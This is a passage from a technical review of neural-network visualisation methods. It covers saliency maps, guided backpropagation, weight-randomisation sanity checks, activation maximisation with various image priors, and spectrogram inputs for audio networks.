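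The match is not exact, because pooling still selects a position when a whole region is inactive, and keeps only one unit when several are active. Nie and colleagues say this might explain the texture-like patterns in deconvnet pictures. When they added max-pooling to their small random network, the deconvnet picture changed from noise to a recognisable cat.

| Method | Information it takes from the image | Random network without pooling | Random network with max-pooling |
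|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Forward signs and any switches | Noise | Noise |
| Deconvnet | Switches only | Noise | Recognisable image |
| Guided backpropagation | Forward signs and any switches | Recognisable image | Recognisable image |

The same pattern appeared in an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, where the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both reproduced the fine detail of the cat photograph. The result fits Springenberg and colleagues' experience with the pooling-free network and the horse experiment in Zeiler's thesis, in which using the wrong pooling positions destroyed nearly all the structure.

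### What training adds

The proofs do not cover trained networks, in which the filters no longer point in all directions. In the trained VGG-16, the guided picture showed the cat with much of the background removed, whereas the random network had reproduced the whole image. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. Trained first-layer filters mostly detect edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and disappears from the picture. Higher layers remove more patches.

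To find out which layers are responsible, they loaded trained weights up to a given layer and left the later ones random. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, more of the background disappeared. Once all the convolutional layers were trained, training the fully connected layers too made almost no difference. They also tried randomising a single layer of the otherwise trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture, randomising a middle layer left it clean but with much of the background, and randomising a late convolutional layer hardly harmed it.

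So the guided picture contains something the network has learned, but it comes mainly from the convolutional layers and shows little about how the final layers use it. The phrase "unrelated to the network decisions", from the paper's abstract, is fair if "decisions" means the choice between classes, but the picture is still related to the network.

The explanation of why the class does not matter in a trained network is weaker than the proofs. Nie and colleagues compared two units in the first fully connected layer, found that their weights had very similar histograms, and inferred that all units in that layer would give nearly the same picture. But a histogram does not show which connection has which weight, so two units with identical histograms could respond to quite different feature maps. The layer-swapping experiment is better evidence because it shows directly that the fully connected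 weights hardly affect the picture.

They also changed a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby". The saliency map changed significantly, but the other two pictures did not. This is only an illustration from one photograph, but it points to a practical problem. Someone using guided backpropagation to find out why the network made this mistake would see almost the same picture as for the correct answer.

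### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test. If a method explains what a network has learned, its pictures should change when that learning is destroyed. In the cascading version, they replaced the weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed a new picture after each step. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained. They tested the large ImageNet classifier Inception v3 and small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

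They compared the pictures before and after using four scores. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two pictures rank their pixels, one computed with signed pixel values and the other with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the fourth score compares the directions of edges.

The gradient changed as the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues report that guided backpropagation's pictures did not change in any network, however many layers they randomised. That sounds stronger than the result from Nie and colleagues, whose guided pictures gained or lost background depending on which convolutional layers had trained weights. The two studies used different networks and photographs, but both found that randomising the final layers leaves guided pictures almost unchanged.

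In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation did better on this test, as its pictures changed visibly. But they still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer who saw only the picture from the mistrained network could easily have accepted it.

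A picture full of well-placed edges is weak evidence of learning, because even a random filter can produce an outline of the object with the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that applies a single 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU, then adds up all the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In an area of uniform brightness, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient.

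In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested the deconvnet, which Adebayo and colleagues had not included, along with guided backpropagation and several other methods that alter the gradient. They ran the tests with 200 images on VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a small network. They report that all of these methods except DeepLIFT are insensitive to the weights of the later layers.

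Sixt and colleagues' explanation centres on negative signals. In methods that pass down only positive contributions, each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeating this tends to pull different signals towards the same direction. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the signal (1, 0) into (2, 1), then (5, 4), then (14, 13). It turns (0, 1) into (1, 2), then (4, 5), then (13, 14). After three layers, the two signals point in almost the same direction. This proof does not apply directly to the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, which use negative weights and then delete the negative signals. For these, Sixt and colleagues rely on Nie and colleagues' analysis.

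Pictures can also survive randomisation for another reason. Some methods multiply the gradient by the input image, and Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, showed that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the result. Without it, the similarity between the pictures before and after randomisation fell by almost half. In a text classifier, the explanations changed with the weights whether or not the methods multiplied by the input. A method's result on photographs may therefore not hold for other kinds of data, and anyone running the test should leave out the multiplication or run the test both with and without it.

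### Does the test depend on the task?

The randomisation test assumes that a faithful picture must differ between a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute this in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct picture for a trained network would highlight it. A random network also responds to the digit, so a correct picture for it could look much the same. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, could cause a similar problem. If so, guided backpropagation's failure might be due to the task rather than the method.

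They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to something that a random network would not. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell these from the complete digits. For complete digits, the guided pictures from this network clearly differed from those of a random network.

In the second task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. The guided picture highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, in which only one photograph determined the label. After training, the network was right about 77% of the time, and its guided pictures showed only the photograph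 that determined the label. A random network and one trained on ordinary ImageNet gave pictures that showed both photographs.

Plain gradients also passed these tests, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients over guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld did not test the deconvnet, and their evidence is example pictures, whereas Adebayo and colleagues also computed similarity scores. But the examples do refute the claim that guided backpropagation's pictures never depend on what a network has learned.

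Yona and Greenfeld do not answer the objection about classes. They compared different networks, each with its own trained weights, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different logits of the same network. Guided backpropagation could easily react to a change of weights and ignore a change of logit, because training alters the convolutional layers that determine which patches survive, while choosing another logit changes only the starting point. The layer-swapping experiment suggests the same. The reply therefore supports guided backpropagation as a rough guide to what the convolutional layers let through, but not as an explanation of a particular class score.

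### From class scores to single units

Most of these experiments start from a logit, but Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet on single units in convolutional layers. Such a unit has far fewer connections than a logit, so its picture might be more specific.

There is little reason for this hope in random networks. The argument about active filters works on each patch separately and does not depend on the output being a class score, so it should hold equally for a second-layer unit. The guided picture for that unit would then be a copy of the pixels in its receptive field.

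Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through a trained AlexNet and kept the switches and forward signs from that pass fixed. They started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, and from a random positive mixture of all the units. The picture barely changed, although it should have if it described the chosen unit. This was true from both the last pooling layer and the logits, and the differences were smaller from the logits, the deeper layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the picture depends mainly on the information stored during the forward pass and is a poor direct description of the unit, especially a deep one.

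In a separate test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the returning signal at a chosen layer with random numbers. The altered gradients tended towards a single direction whatever the starting signal, again except for DeepLIFT. This suggests that the problem is not confined to logits, although a random signal covers every position in a layer, which is not quite the same as starting from one unit.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same lack of selectivity for the plain gradient, but Nie and colleagues found it to be highly sensitive to the class. They may disagree because they compared the pictures differently. Two noisy maps can cover the same part of a photograph and look alike to a viewer, yet differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. If this explains the disagreement, the class affects the fine detail of a saliency map more than which object the map highlights.

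These results change how one should read the nine projections that Zeiler and Fergus printed for each feature map. The nine images were chosen because they excited the map strongly, so they already show what it responds to, even without the projections. If all nine projections show dogs' faces, the reason may be that all nine photographs contain dogs' faces and the backward pass preserves conspicuous edges. The limited size of each projection follows from the receptive field, so it is not evidence that the projection shows what the map detects. The occlusion test does not settle the matter either, because a projection from a different unit with the same receptive field might also have passed it.

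The map that responds to grass is harder to explain away, because its projections showed the background and left out more conspicuous objects. A test could keep the nine photographs and their switches but project a different feature map from the same positions. If the grass appeared again, its appearance would not be specific to the original map.

The objection is weakest for the lower layers. In the network without pooling, the deconvnet produced distinct patterns for the filters of the first three layers without using a photograph, so these patterns must have come from the weights. The procedure failed for higher layers, so the sharp detail in a projection from a high layer probably depends much more on the photograph than the detail in one from a low layer.

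Activation maximisation avoids this particular problem, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out, because no chosen photograph supplies the switches and forward signs.

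## Synthesising an image that excites a unit

The result of activation maximisation depends on the network's weights, the starting point and any constraints on the image. Most research since 2009 has focused on the constraints, because without them the method produces unreadable noise for large image classifiers.

### The procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a target, such as one unit, the sum of a whole feature map, or a logit.
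2. Choose a starting image, often random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and backpropagate from the target to the pixels to get the gradient.
4. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
5. Apply the constraints, for instance by rescaling the image or blurring it slightly.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the target stops rising or passes a chosen threshold, or for a fixed number of rounds.

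Maximising a single convolutional unit changes only the pixels in its receptive field, but a feature map responds at every position, so maximising it can spread its pattern over the whole image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used whole feature maps in their web article *Feature Visualization*. They also describe DeepDream, which maximises the sum of the squares of all activations in a layer.

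In a ReLU network, it is safer to maximise a unit's value before the ReLU than after it. If the unit outputs zero for the starting image, the gradient of its output is also zero and the ascent never begins. Erhan and colleagues defined the activation as the weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus its bias, which avoids this problem.

### Two ways to limit the image

Multiplying a whole image by ten can raise a unit's response without changing the pattern, so the size of the image needs a limit. Erhan and colleagues fixed it in advance:

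x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the unit's activation, ‖x‖ is the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values) and ρ is the chosen size. Simonyan and colleagues let the size vary but subtracted a penalty for it:

I* = arg max S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S is the logit of the chosen class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A linear unit that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ shows how the two objectives differ. Its gradient is (3, 4) for every input, so without a limit the response grows by the same amount at every step, indefinitely.

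With the norm fixed at 1, the best input is the weights divided by their norm, (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5. Gradient ascent approaches this input gradually. It starts from (1, 0), where the response is 3. Adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4), and rescaling to norm 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), where the response is 4.04. A second step gives (0.88, 0.48), where the response is 4.56.

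With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the gradient of the whole objective is (3, 4) − 0.2(x₁, x₂), which is zero at (15, 20). Starting from zero with a step size of 1, gradient ascent first moves to (3, 4), then (5.4, 7.2), then (7.32, 9.76). Doubling λ would halve the result to (7.5, 10).

Both results point in the same direction as the weights and differ only in length, a difference that scaling the picture for display removes. A first-layer unit is linear before its ReLU, so maximising either objective gives the unit's own filter. In deeper layers, the gradient changes as units switch on and off during the ascent. The ascent can then stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

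### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues tried the fixed-norm version on second- and third-layer units of networks they had trained without labels. The training data were 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and 100,000 patches of natural images (12 by 12 pixels). They started from random pixel values between 0 and 1 and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples. On the digits, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 made the results worse, so they allowed values outside that range.

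They ran the ascent from nine random starts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of its input and could have had many local maxima. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like distorted digits, and those from natural images included corners. They also fed each unit's best pattern back into the network, recorded the other units' responses, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to the units they came from.

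When the patches grew to 20 by 20 pixels, different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple images. They made similar observations after supervised training, so they did not think the use of labels was responsible. A photograph given to an ImageNet classifier has more than a hundred times as many pixels as a 20 by 20 patch, and its objects appear in many poses and settings.

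The evidence is less clear on how far the agreement disappears in large networks. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) show four random runs for each selected feature map and class in a network like AlexNet. The runs differ more in higher layers, especially from the first fully connected layer onwards. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) report in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that different random starts often converge to similar images. Such convergence is poor evidence that a unit has only one preferred input, because ascents from noise may all miss the same alternatives.

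### Class scores in an ImageNet classifier

Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Labels made it easier to choose which unit to excite, since each class has its own output unit. They had subtracted the average training image from every photograph during training, so the image of zeros they started from represented that average. They added it back for display. The results were recognisable for several classes, but single images combined different aspects of a class, and later papers cite ostrich heads without bodies as an example.

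Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's logit, since its probability also rises when other classes score lower. In a network with two classes whose logits are 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 88%. Raising its logit to 3 increases the probability to 95%, but so does lowering the other logit to −1. They also tried maximising the probability, and the pictures were less clear.

There may be a second reason for the poor pictures. Nguyen and colleagues write out the gradient of the probability p of a class:

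gradient of p = p × (gradient of its logit − the average gradient of all logits, weighted by their probabilities)

At the start of an ascent with 1,000 equally likely classes, the target class has a probability p of 0.001. The gradient of p is proportional to p, so it is tiny. The logarithm of p has the same maximum, but its gradient lacks this factor. Nguyen and colleagues report that the logarithm works well when a generator network constrains the image. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent formula and found it no better than the raw probability, but their constraints were weaker, which may explain the difference.

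An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to produce a high logit for "impala" too, because the two antelopes look alike. Such an image shows what counts in favour of the class, but it may not show what distinguishes the class from similar ones. To show that, the objective has to include the other logits.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

Nguyen and colleagues show the result of an unconstrained ascent from random noise towards "bell pepper". The network classified the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a dense, fine-grained pattern. Patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next have a high spatial frequency, while broad areas and gradual shading have a low one.

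The number of pixels is part of the explanation. Yosinski and colleagues used images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 values. If changing each value by a barely visible amount adds only 0.0001 to the score, all the changes together add about 15. The effects add up in this way because networks behave roughly linearly over small changes. Adversarial examples, photographs with tiny alterations that make a network give the wrong label, work for the same reason. This explains why an image need not resemble anything to score highly, but not why the changes favour fine patterns.

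Pooling and convolutions with a stride larger than one leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and each step of gradient ascent adds some of this pattern to the image. Olah and colleagues suspect that these patterns contribute to the high-frequency noise in synthesised images.

Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the weights. Natural images contain more energy at low frequencies, so first-layer filters for coarse edges tend to have larger activations than filters for fine ones. In their measurements, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. For a second-layer unit to use both, its weights from the fine filters may have to be larger. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would then change fine patterns more than coarse ones. The researchers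 call this a tentative hypothesis, and they do not report measuring whether the second-layer weights compensate in this way. The two explanations are compatible, and Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the effect.

### Constraints on the pixels

Yosinski and colleagues apply a constraint as an operation on the image, r, after each gradient step:

x ← r(x + η · gradient)

Here η is the step size. Any operation will do, even one that does not correspond to a penalty in a formula. They tested four:

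- Decay multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. For the linear unit above, it has the same effect as Simonyan and colleagues' penalty. If the decay is too strong, the ascent fails.
- Blurring removes fine patterns. To save time, one can blur every few steps instead of every step.
- Clipping by norm sets the faintest pixels to zero. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so without clipping the background also fills with patterns that add a little to the response.
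- Clipping by contribution sets a pixel to zero if removing it would hardly change the activation. Testing every pixel would need one forward pass each, so Yosinski and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the pixel's values by their gradients and summing over the colours.

Each operation helped on its own, but combining them worked better. The researchers generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that produced recognisable pictures that looked different from one another.

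| Decay per step | Blur width | Steps between blurs | Clipped by norm | Clipped by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | 20% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 90% |

For the class "gorilla", the first combination tended to show a few important regions, the second fine patterns and the third broad ones. All three come from the same logit of the same network, so a picture's style is weak evidence about the network. Yosinski and colleagues considered the third combination the best, but recommend looking at all four together. They chose the settings by eye to make the images recognisable, so a recognisable picture is partly a result of that choice.

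Blurring also removes real edges, so the image synthesised for a unit that responds to fine fur may be soft and blotchy. A bilateral filter reduces this problem because it smooths an area but leaves strong edges sharp.

Mahendran and Vedaldi used a penalty on total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. One version adds up the squared differences. An alternating row of pixels (0, 4, 0, 4) scores 48, a single sharp edge (0, 0, 4, 4) scores 16, and a gradual ramp from 0 to 4 over four pixels scores only 5.3. The penalty therefore favours soft transitions even where a sharp one would excite the unit more.

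### Random transformations and Fourier coefficients

In 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka discouraged fine patterns without a penalty by shifting the image a random amount before each gradient step. Fine patterns often depend on exactly how the pixels line up with the network's filters and pooling regions, so a pattern that excites the unit at one position may not do so a pixel away. A broad shape still excites the unit after the shift, so the gradient steps continue to strengthen it.

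Olah and colleagues combined several such changes. They added a 16-pixel margin around the image and, in each of 2,560 steps, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cut off the margin. The drawback is that if a unit depends on exact alignment or angle, its picture is an average over several alignments or angles.

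Olah and colleagues also adjusted scaled Fourier coefficients instead of pixels, so that low frequencies change more easily than high ones. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and each coefficient gives the strength and position of one wave. Suppose the scale is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one. The scale enters once in the gradient and once when the program rebuilds the image, so with plain gradient ascent and equal gradients the broad wave grows 100 times as fast. They used the optimiser Adam, which evens out the sizes of the gradients, so the ratio is closer to 10. They also separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

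Changing the coordinates doesn't rule out any image or alter which image is best, but it does change which images the ascent reaches first. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or lead it to different local maxima. Ordinary ascent was still improving slowly after very many steps, so the comparison had no clear end point. In practice, the picture depends on when one stops, so the number of steps should be reported with the other settings.

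### Units with several preferred inputs

A single picture is misleading if the unit responds to several different things. Yosinski and colleagues describe a fifth-layer feature map for which the nine photographs that excited it most show dogs' faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their camera. The images synthesised by activation maximisation partly showed the flowers, but the nine photographs and their deconvnet projections contained none.

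Gradient ascent often mixes several of a unit's preferred inputs into one image or shows only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, separated them by starting the ascent from different images. For a given class, they recorded the 4,096 activations of the second-to-last layer for each of roughly 1,300 training photographs. They reduced each photograph's activations to two coordinates, grouped the photographs into ten clusters and averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. They used the ten blurry averages as starting images.

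For "bell pepper", the results included a single red pepper, several peppers together and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce and the front of a shop. The network labelled some of the grocery-store images first as a fruit, such as figs, and second as a grocery store. For each hidden unit, the researchers clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that excited it most. The first two layers showed no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the images began to differ in rotation and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects.

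This method reintroduces real photographs. An average of 15 photographs of green peppers already contains the colour and rough layout of the final picture, so we cannot attribute these to the network alone. The user also chooses the number of clusters, so choosing ten produces ten pictures even if the unit has only two preferred inputs.

Olah and colleagues instead generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different. To measure the difference, they compared which channels of a layer were active together in each image. Without this reward, one unit's image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. With it, some images had no eyes or had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture. The dataset examples supported this reading and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, rewarding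 difference can add unrelated details, which the researchers say sometimes include eyes.

Sometimes the varied images synthesised for a unit had no common theme, as with one unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that single units may not be the right things to visualise. They also applied the method to directions, which are weighted combinations of units in a layer. They found random directions interpretable fairly often, but less often than single units.

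Repeated fragments, such as a dozen pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper, are harder to interpret. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape while the ascent adds another piece more easily than it assembles one object. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition in 2016 by starting with strong blurring and then changing the centre of the image more than the edges. The pictures more often contained one central object, as ImageNet photographs do, but the constraint favours a central object, so this does not prove that the network had learned the whole shape. Yosinski and colleagues provide better evidence, because their beetle images contained structures over 100 pixels long even though their method had no bias towards the centre.

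### Generator networks as priors

Hand-made constraints control smoothness and colour but cannot require that an image contain a plausible object. A generator network can. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method from 2016 that uses a generator G, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers, the code, into an image. They trained it to reconstruct photographs from the activations of the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and to make the results hard to distinguish from real photographs. To visualise a unit, they change the code instead of the pixels:

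h* = arg max a(G(h)) − R(h)

Here h is the code, a is the unit's activation and R keeps the code within a realistic range. Each step backpropagates the gradient through the visualised network to the image and then through the generator to the code. The generator can produce only certain images, so the result looks far more natural than an image made by changing the pixels directly.

The first version produced images that varied little and resembled the nine real photographs that activated the unit most. A later version added a learned model of likely codes and a little noise at each step, and produced more varied images.

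With such a strong prior, it is hard to tell whether a feature comes from the visualised network or from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training CaffeNet on photographs with swapped colour channels. The generator had learned from normal photographs, yet the synthesised images had the swapped colours, so the prior does not simply overwrite what the network has learned about colour. The test is weaker evidence about shape, because the swapped photographs had the same shapes as the normal ones.

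Some synthesised inputs gave surprising results that suggested hypotheses, which the researchers then confirmed with tests on real data. They searched for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still described a bird. For a network that recognises activities in videos, they synthesised whole videos whose frames had little to do with each other. Shuffling the frames of real videos hardly changed that network's top labels, which suggests that it ignored their order.

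### What a stronger prior costs

One can write all these methods as versions of the same update, which Nguyen and colleagues derive from a procedure for drawing random samples:

x ← x + ε₁ · gradient of log p(y|x) + ε₂ · gradient of log p(x) + noise

The first term raises the probability the network assigns to the target y. The second makes the image more probable under a model of natural images, and the noise adds variety. Setting ε₂ to zero gives plain gradient ascent. If the image model is a Gaussian centred on zero for each pixel, the second term gives simple decay, shrinking pixel values towards zero. A generator acts as a much more detailed model of natural images.

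Only the first term contains the visualised network. A larger second term makes the picture more natural, but less of the picture can then be attributed to the unit. Olah and colleagues describe a range with plain ascent at one end and real dataset examples at the other. Plain ascent avoids the dataset's correlations, but its images may have no bearing on how the network behaves in use. Images nearer the other end are more realistic but bring back those correlations.

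The right number of constraints on the image depends on the purpose. One should use few to test whether a classifier is easy to fool, and more to find out how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. A feature that appears under several different priors is less likely to come from any one of them.

### Vision transformers and fixed magnitudes

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others. Activation maximisation needs only a gradient, so it applies to transformers without change, but the older constraints work less well on them. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the Fourier method to each of the 1,000 logits of a vision transformer and averaged the spectra of the resulting images. These images had much more energy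 at high frequencies than natural photographs do, an excess the researchers had not seen with older networks such as VGG.

The MACO method separates each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude, the strength of the wave, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. It fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases. The image therefore has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail at every step, and there are half as many numbers to adjust. This choice is based on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. MACO still uses random crops and added noise, but no other transformations.

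For a linear unit, optimising under this constraint no longer recovers the filter. The best image has the filter's phases but the magnitudes of an average photograph. If a unit responds most to a pure grating, a single repeated wave, the method can't produce one, because the constraint spreads energy over all frequencies. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

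They also measured the trade-off on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes. The plausibility distance below measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class in the network's internal representation. FID compares a whole set of synthetic images with a set of photographs, using features from a separate classifier. In both columns, lower values indicate more natural images. Each row marked "also" removes one more component than the row above it.

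| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The transparency mask hides regions that had little influence during the ascent. Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit but made the images less natural. But full MACO beat the full Fourier method on all three measures, so a better constraint can improve naturalness without lowering the activation. These measures don't show whether the more natural images help people predict a unit's behaviour.

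*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the 2017 recipe, applying it to directions that represent concepts such as "boat" or "cat", because plain ascent often gave high-frequency patterns. Its objective divides the response along the direction by the size of the layer's whole response, which discourages images that excite the whole layer. Miao and Matveev used activation maximisation on the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025).

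### Matching real activations instead of maximising

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the activations of a synthetic image to those of reference images instead of maximising a unit's activation. The references are either random photographs of a class or the image patches most relevant to a hidden unit. They change the synthetic image until the activations of each channel, in several layers, have a similar distribution to those of the references. Repeated patterns produce too many high activations, so this matching discourages them unless the references contain them too.

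The comparison sorts the activations of each image and matches them by rank. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 for the synthetic image and 2, 8 and 4 for a reference image. The targets for the synthetic values are then 8, 2 and 4, and the loss is the mean squared difference, (9 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 3.7. The matching does not depend on position, which may explain why VITAL, like the other methods tested, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

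Matching activations alone would also copy the background, such as grass that appears in every reference image for a beak detector. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit, which they estimate with a backward pass.

They checked whether the network being visualised assigned the class images to the right class. They also checked the images with CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

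| Network and judge | Fourier method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, judged by itself | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% | – |
| ResNet50, judged by CLIP | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ViT-L-16, judged by itself | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% | – |
| ViT-L-16, judged by CLIP | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32, judged by itself | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% | – |
| ViT-L-32, judged by CLIP | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% | 65.8% |

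ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32 are large vision transformers with patches 16 and 32 pixels wide. VITAL's images are clearly the most recognisable, but its reference photographs give it a large advantage. An image with the channel statistics of dog photographs should look like a dog, even if the logit for "dog" depends on only a small part of what those photographs contain. Görgün and colleagues object to generator networks because one cannot tell what in the image comes from the generator. Much the same objection applies to reference photographs, although the visualised network's channels determine which properties of the photographs affect the image.

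The low scores for MACO also conflict with Fel and colleagues' results. In their tests, six other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made for ResNetV2, a related network. The networks, image sizes and judges differed, and each team ran the other methods itself. These methods are sensitive to their settings, so neither set of scores shows how well a rival method would do if its own designers ran it.

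## Working on spectrograms and getting sound back

Deconvolution and activation maximisation need only a grid of numbers as input, so they run on a spectrogram as they do on a photograph. However, the constraints that make synthesised photographs look natural can make a spectrogram less natural. Converting the result to sound also requires information about the waveform that a spectrogram leaves out.

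### From a waveform to a grid

A digital recording is a long row of numbers, or samples. Before computing the Fourier transform of each overlapping frame of samples, a program multiplies the frame by a window, a curve that tapers to zero or nearly zero at both ends. The whole procedure is called the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, define the magnitude at frequency number k as

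|X(k)| = | Σ w(n) · x(n) · e^(−j2πnk/N) |

The sum runs over the N samples x(n) of the frame, w(n) is the window and j is the square root of −1. X(k) is a complex number, m · e^(jφ), before we take its absolute value. The magnitude m is the strength of that frequency, and the phase φ is the wave's position in its cycle at the start of the frame. A spectrogram sets the magnitudes of successive frames side by side and drops the phases.

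Choi and colleagues used frames of 512 samples, each overlapping the next by half, at 11,025 samples per second. The frequencies are 11,025/512 = 21.5 Hz apart. Each frame lasts 46.4 milliseconds and a new one starts every 256/11,025 seconds, or 23.2 milliseconds, so three neighbouring columns of the spectrogram cover the 93 milliseconds that the researchers give as the receptive field of their first layer. A four-second clip becomes a grid of 257 frequencies by 173 time steps. Doubling the frame length would halve the spacing between frequencies to 10.8 Hz, but each column would mix 93 milliseconds of sound.

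Many networks receive a compressed version of this grid. Log compression brings loud and quiet sounds closer together. In decibels, magnitudes of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 become 0, −20 and −40. Another common formula is log(1 + m), which leaves silence at zero. The mel scale compresses the frequency axis roughly as human hearing does:

mel = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

The interval from 100 to 200 Hz spans 133 mels, but the interval from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz spans only 20. A mel spectrogram sums the energy in overlapping triangular bands whose centres are evenly spaced in mels, so the bands are wider in hertz at higher frequencies.

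### How a spectrogram differs from a picture

Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2018) say in *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features* that most methods for explaining image networks are of limited use on spectrograms because the two axes mean different things. On a linear frequency axis, a change of pitch is not even a simple shift.

A note of 220 Hz usually has harmonics at 440, 660 and 880 Hz. Raising it by a musical fifth multiplies all four frequencies by 1.5, which gives 330, 660, 990 and 1,320 Hz. Wyse (2017) points out in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pattern stretches as it moves up. Shifting the original pattern up by 110 Hz would give 330, 550, 770 and 990 Hz, and 550 and 770 are not multiples of 330. On a logarithmic frequency axis, the same fifth would be a pure shift. The constant-Q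 transform has such an axis, and with twelve frequencies per octave, every fifth is a shift of seven rows.

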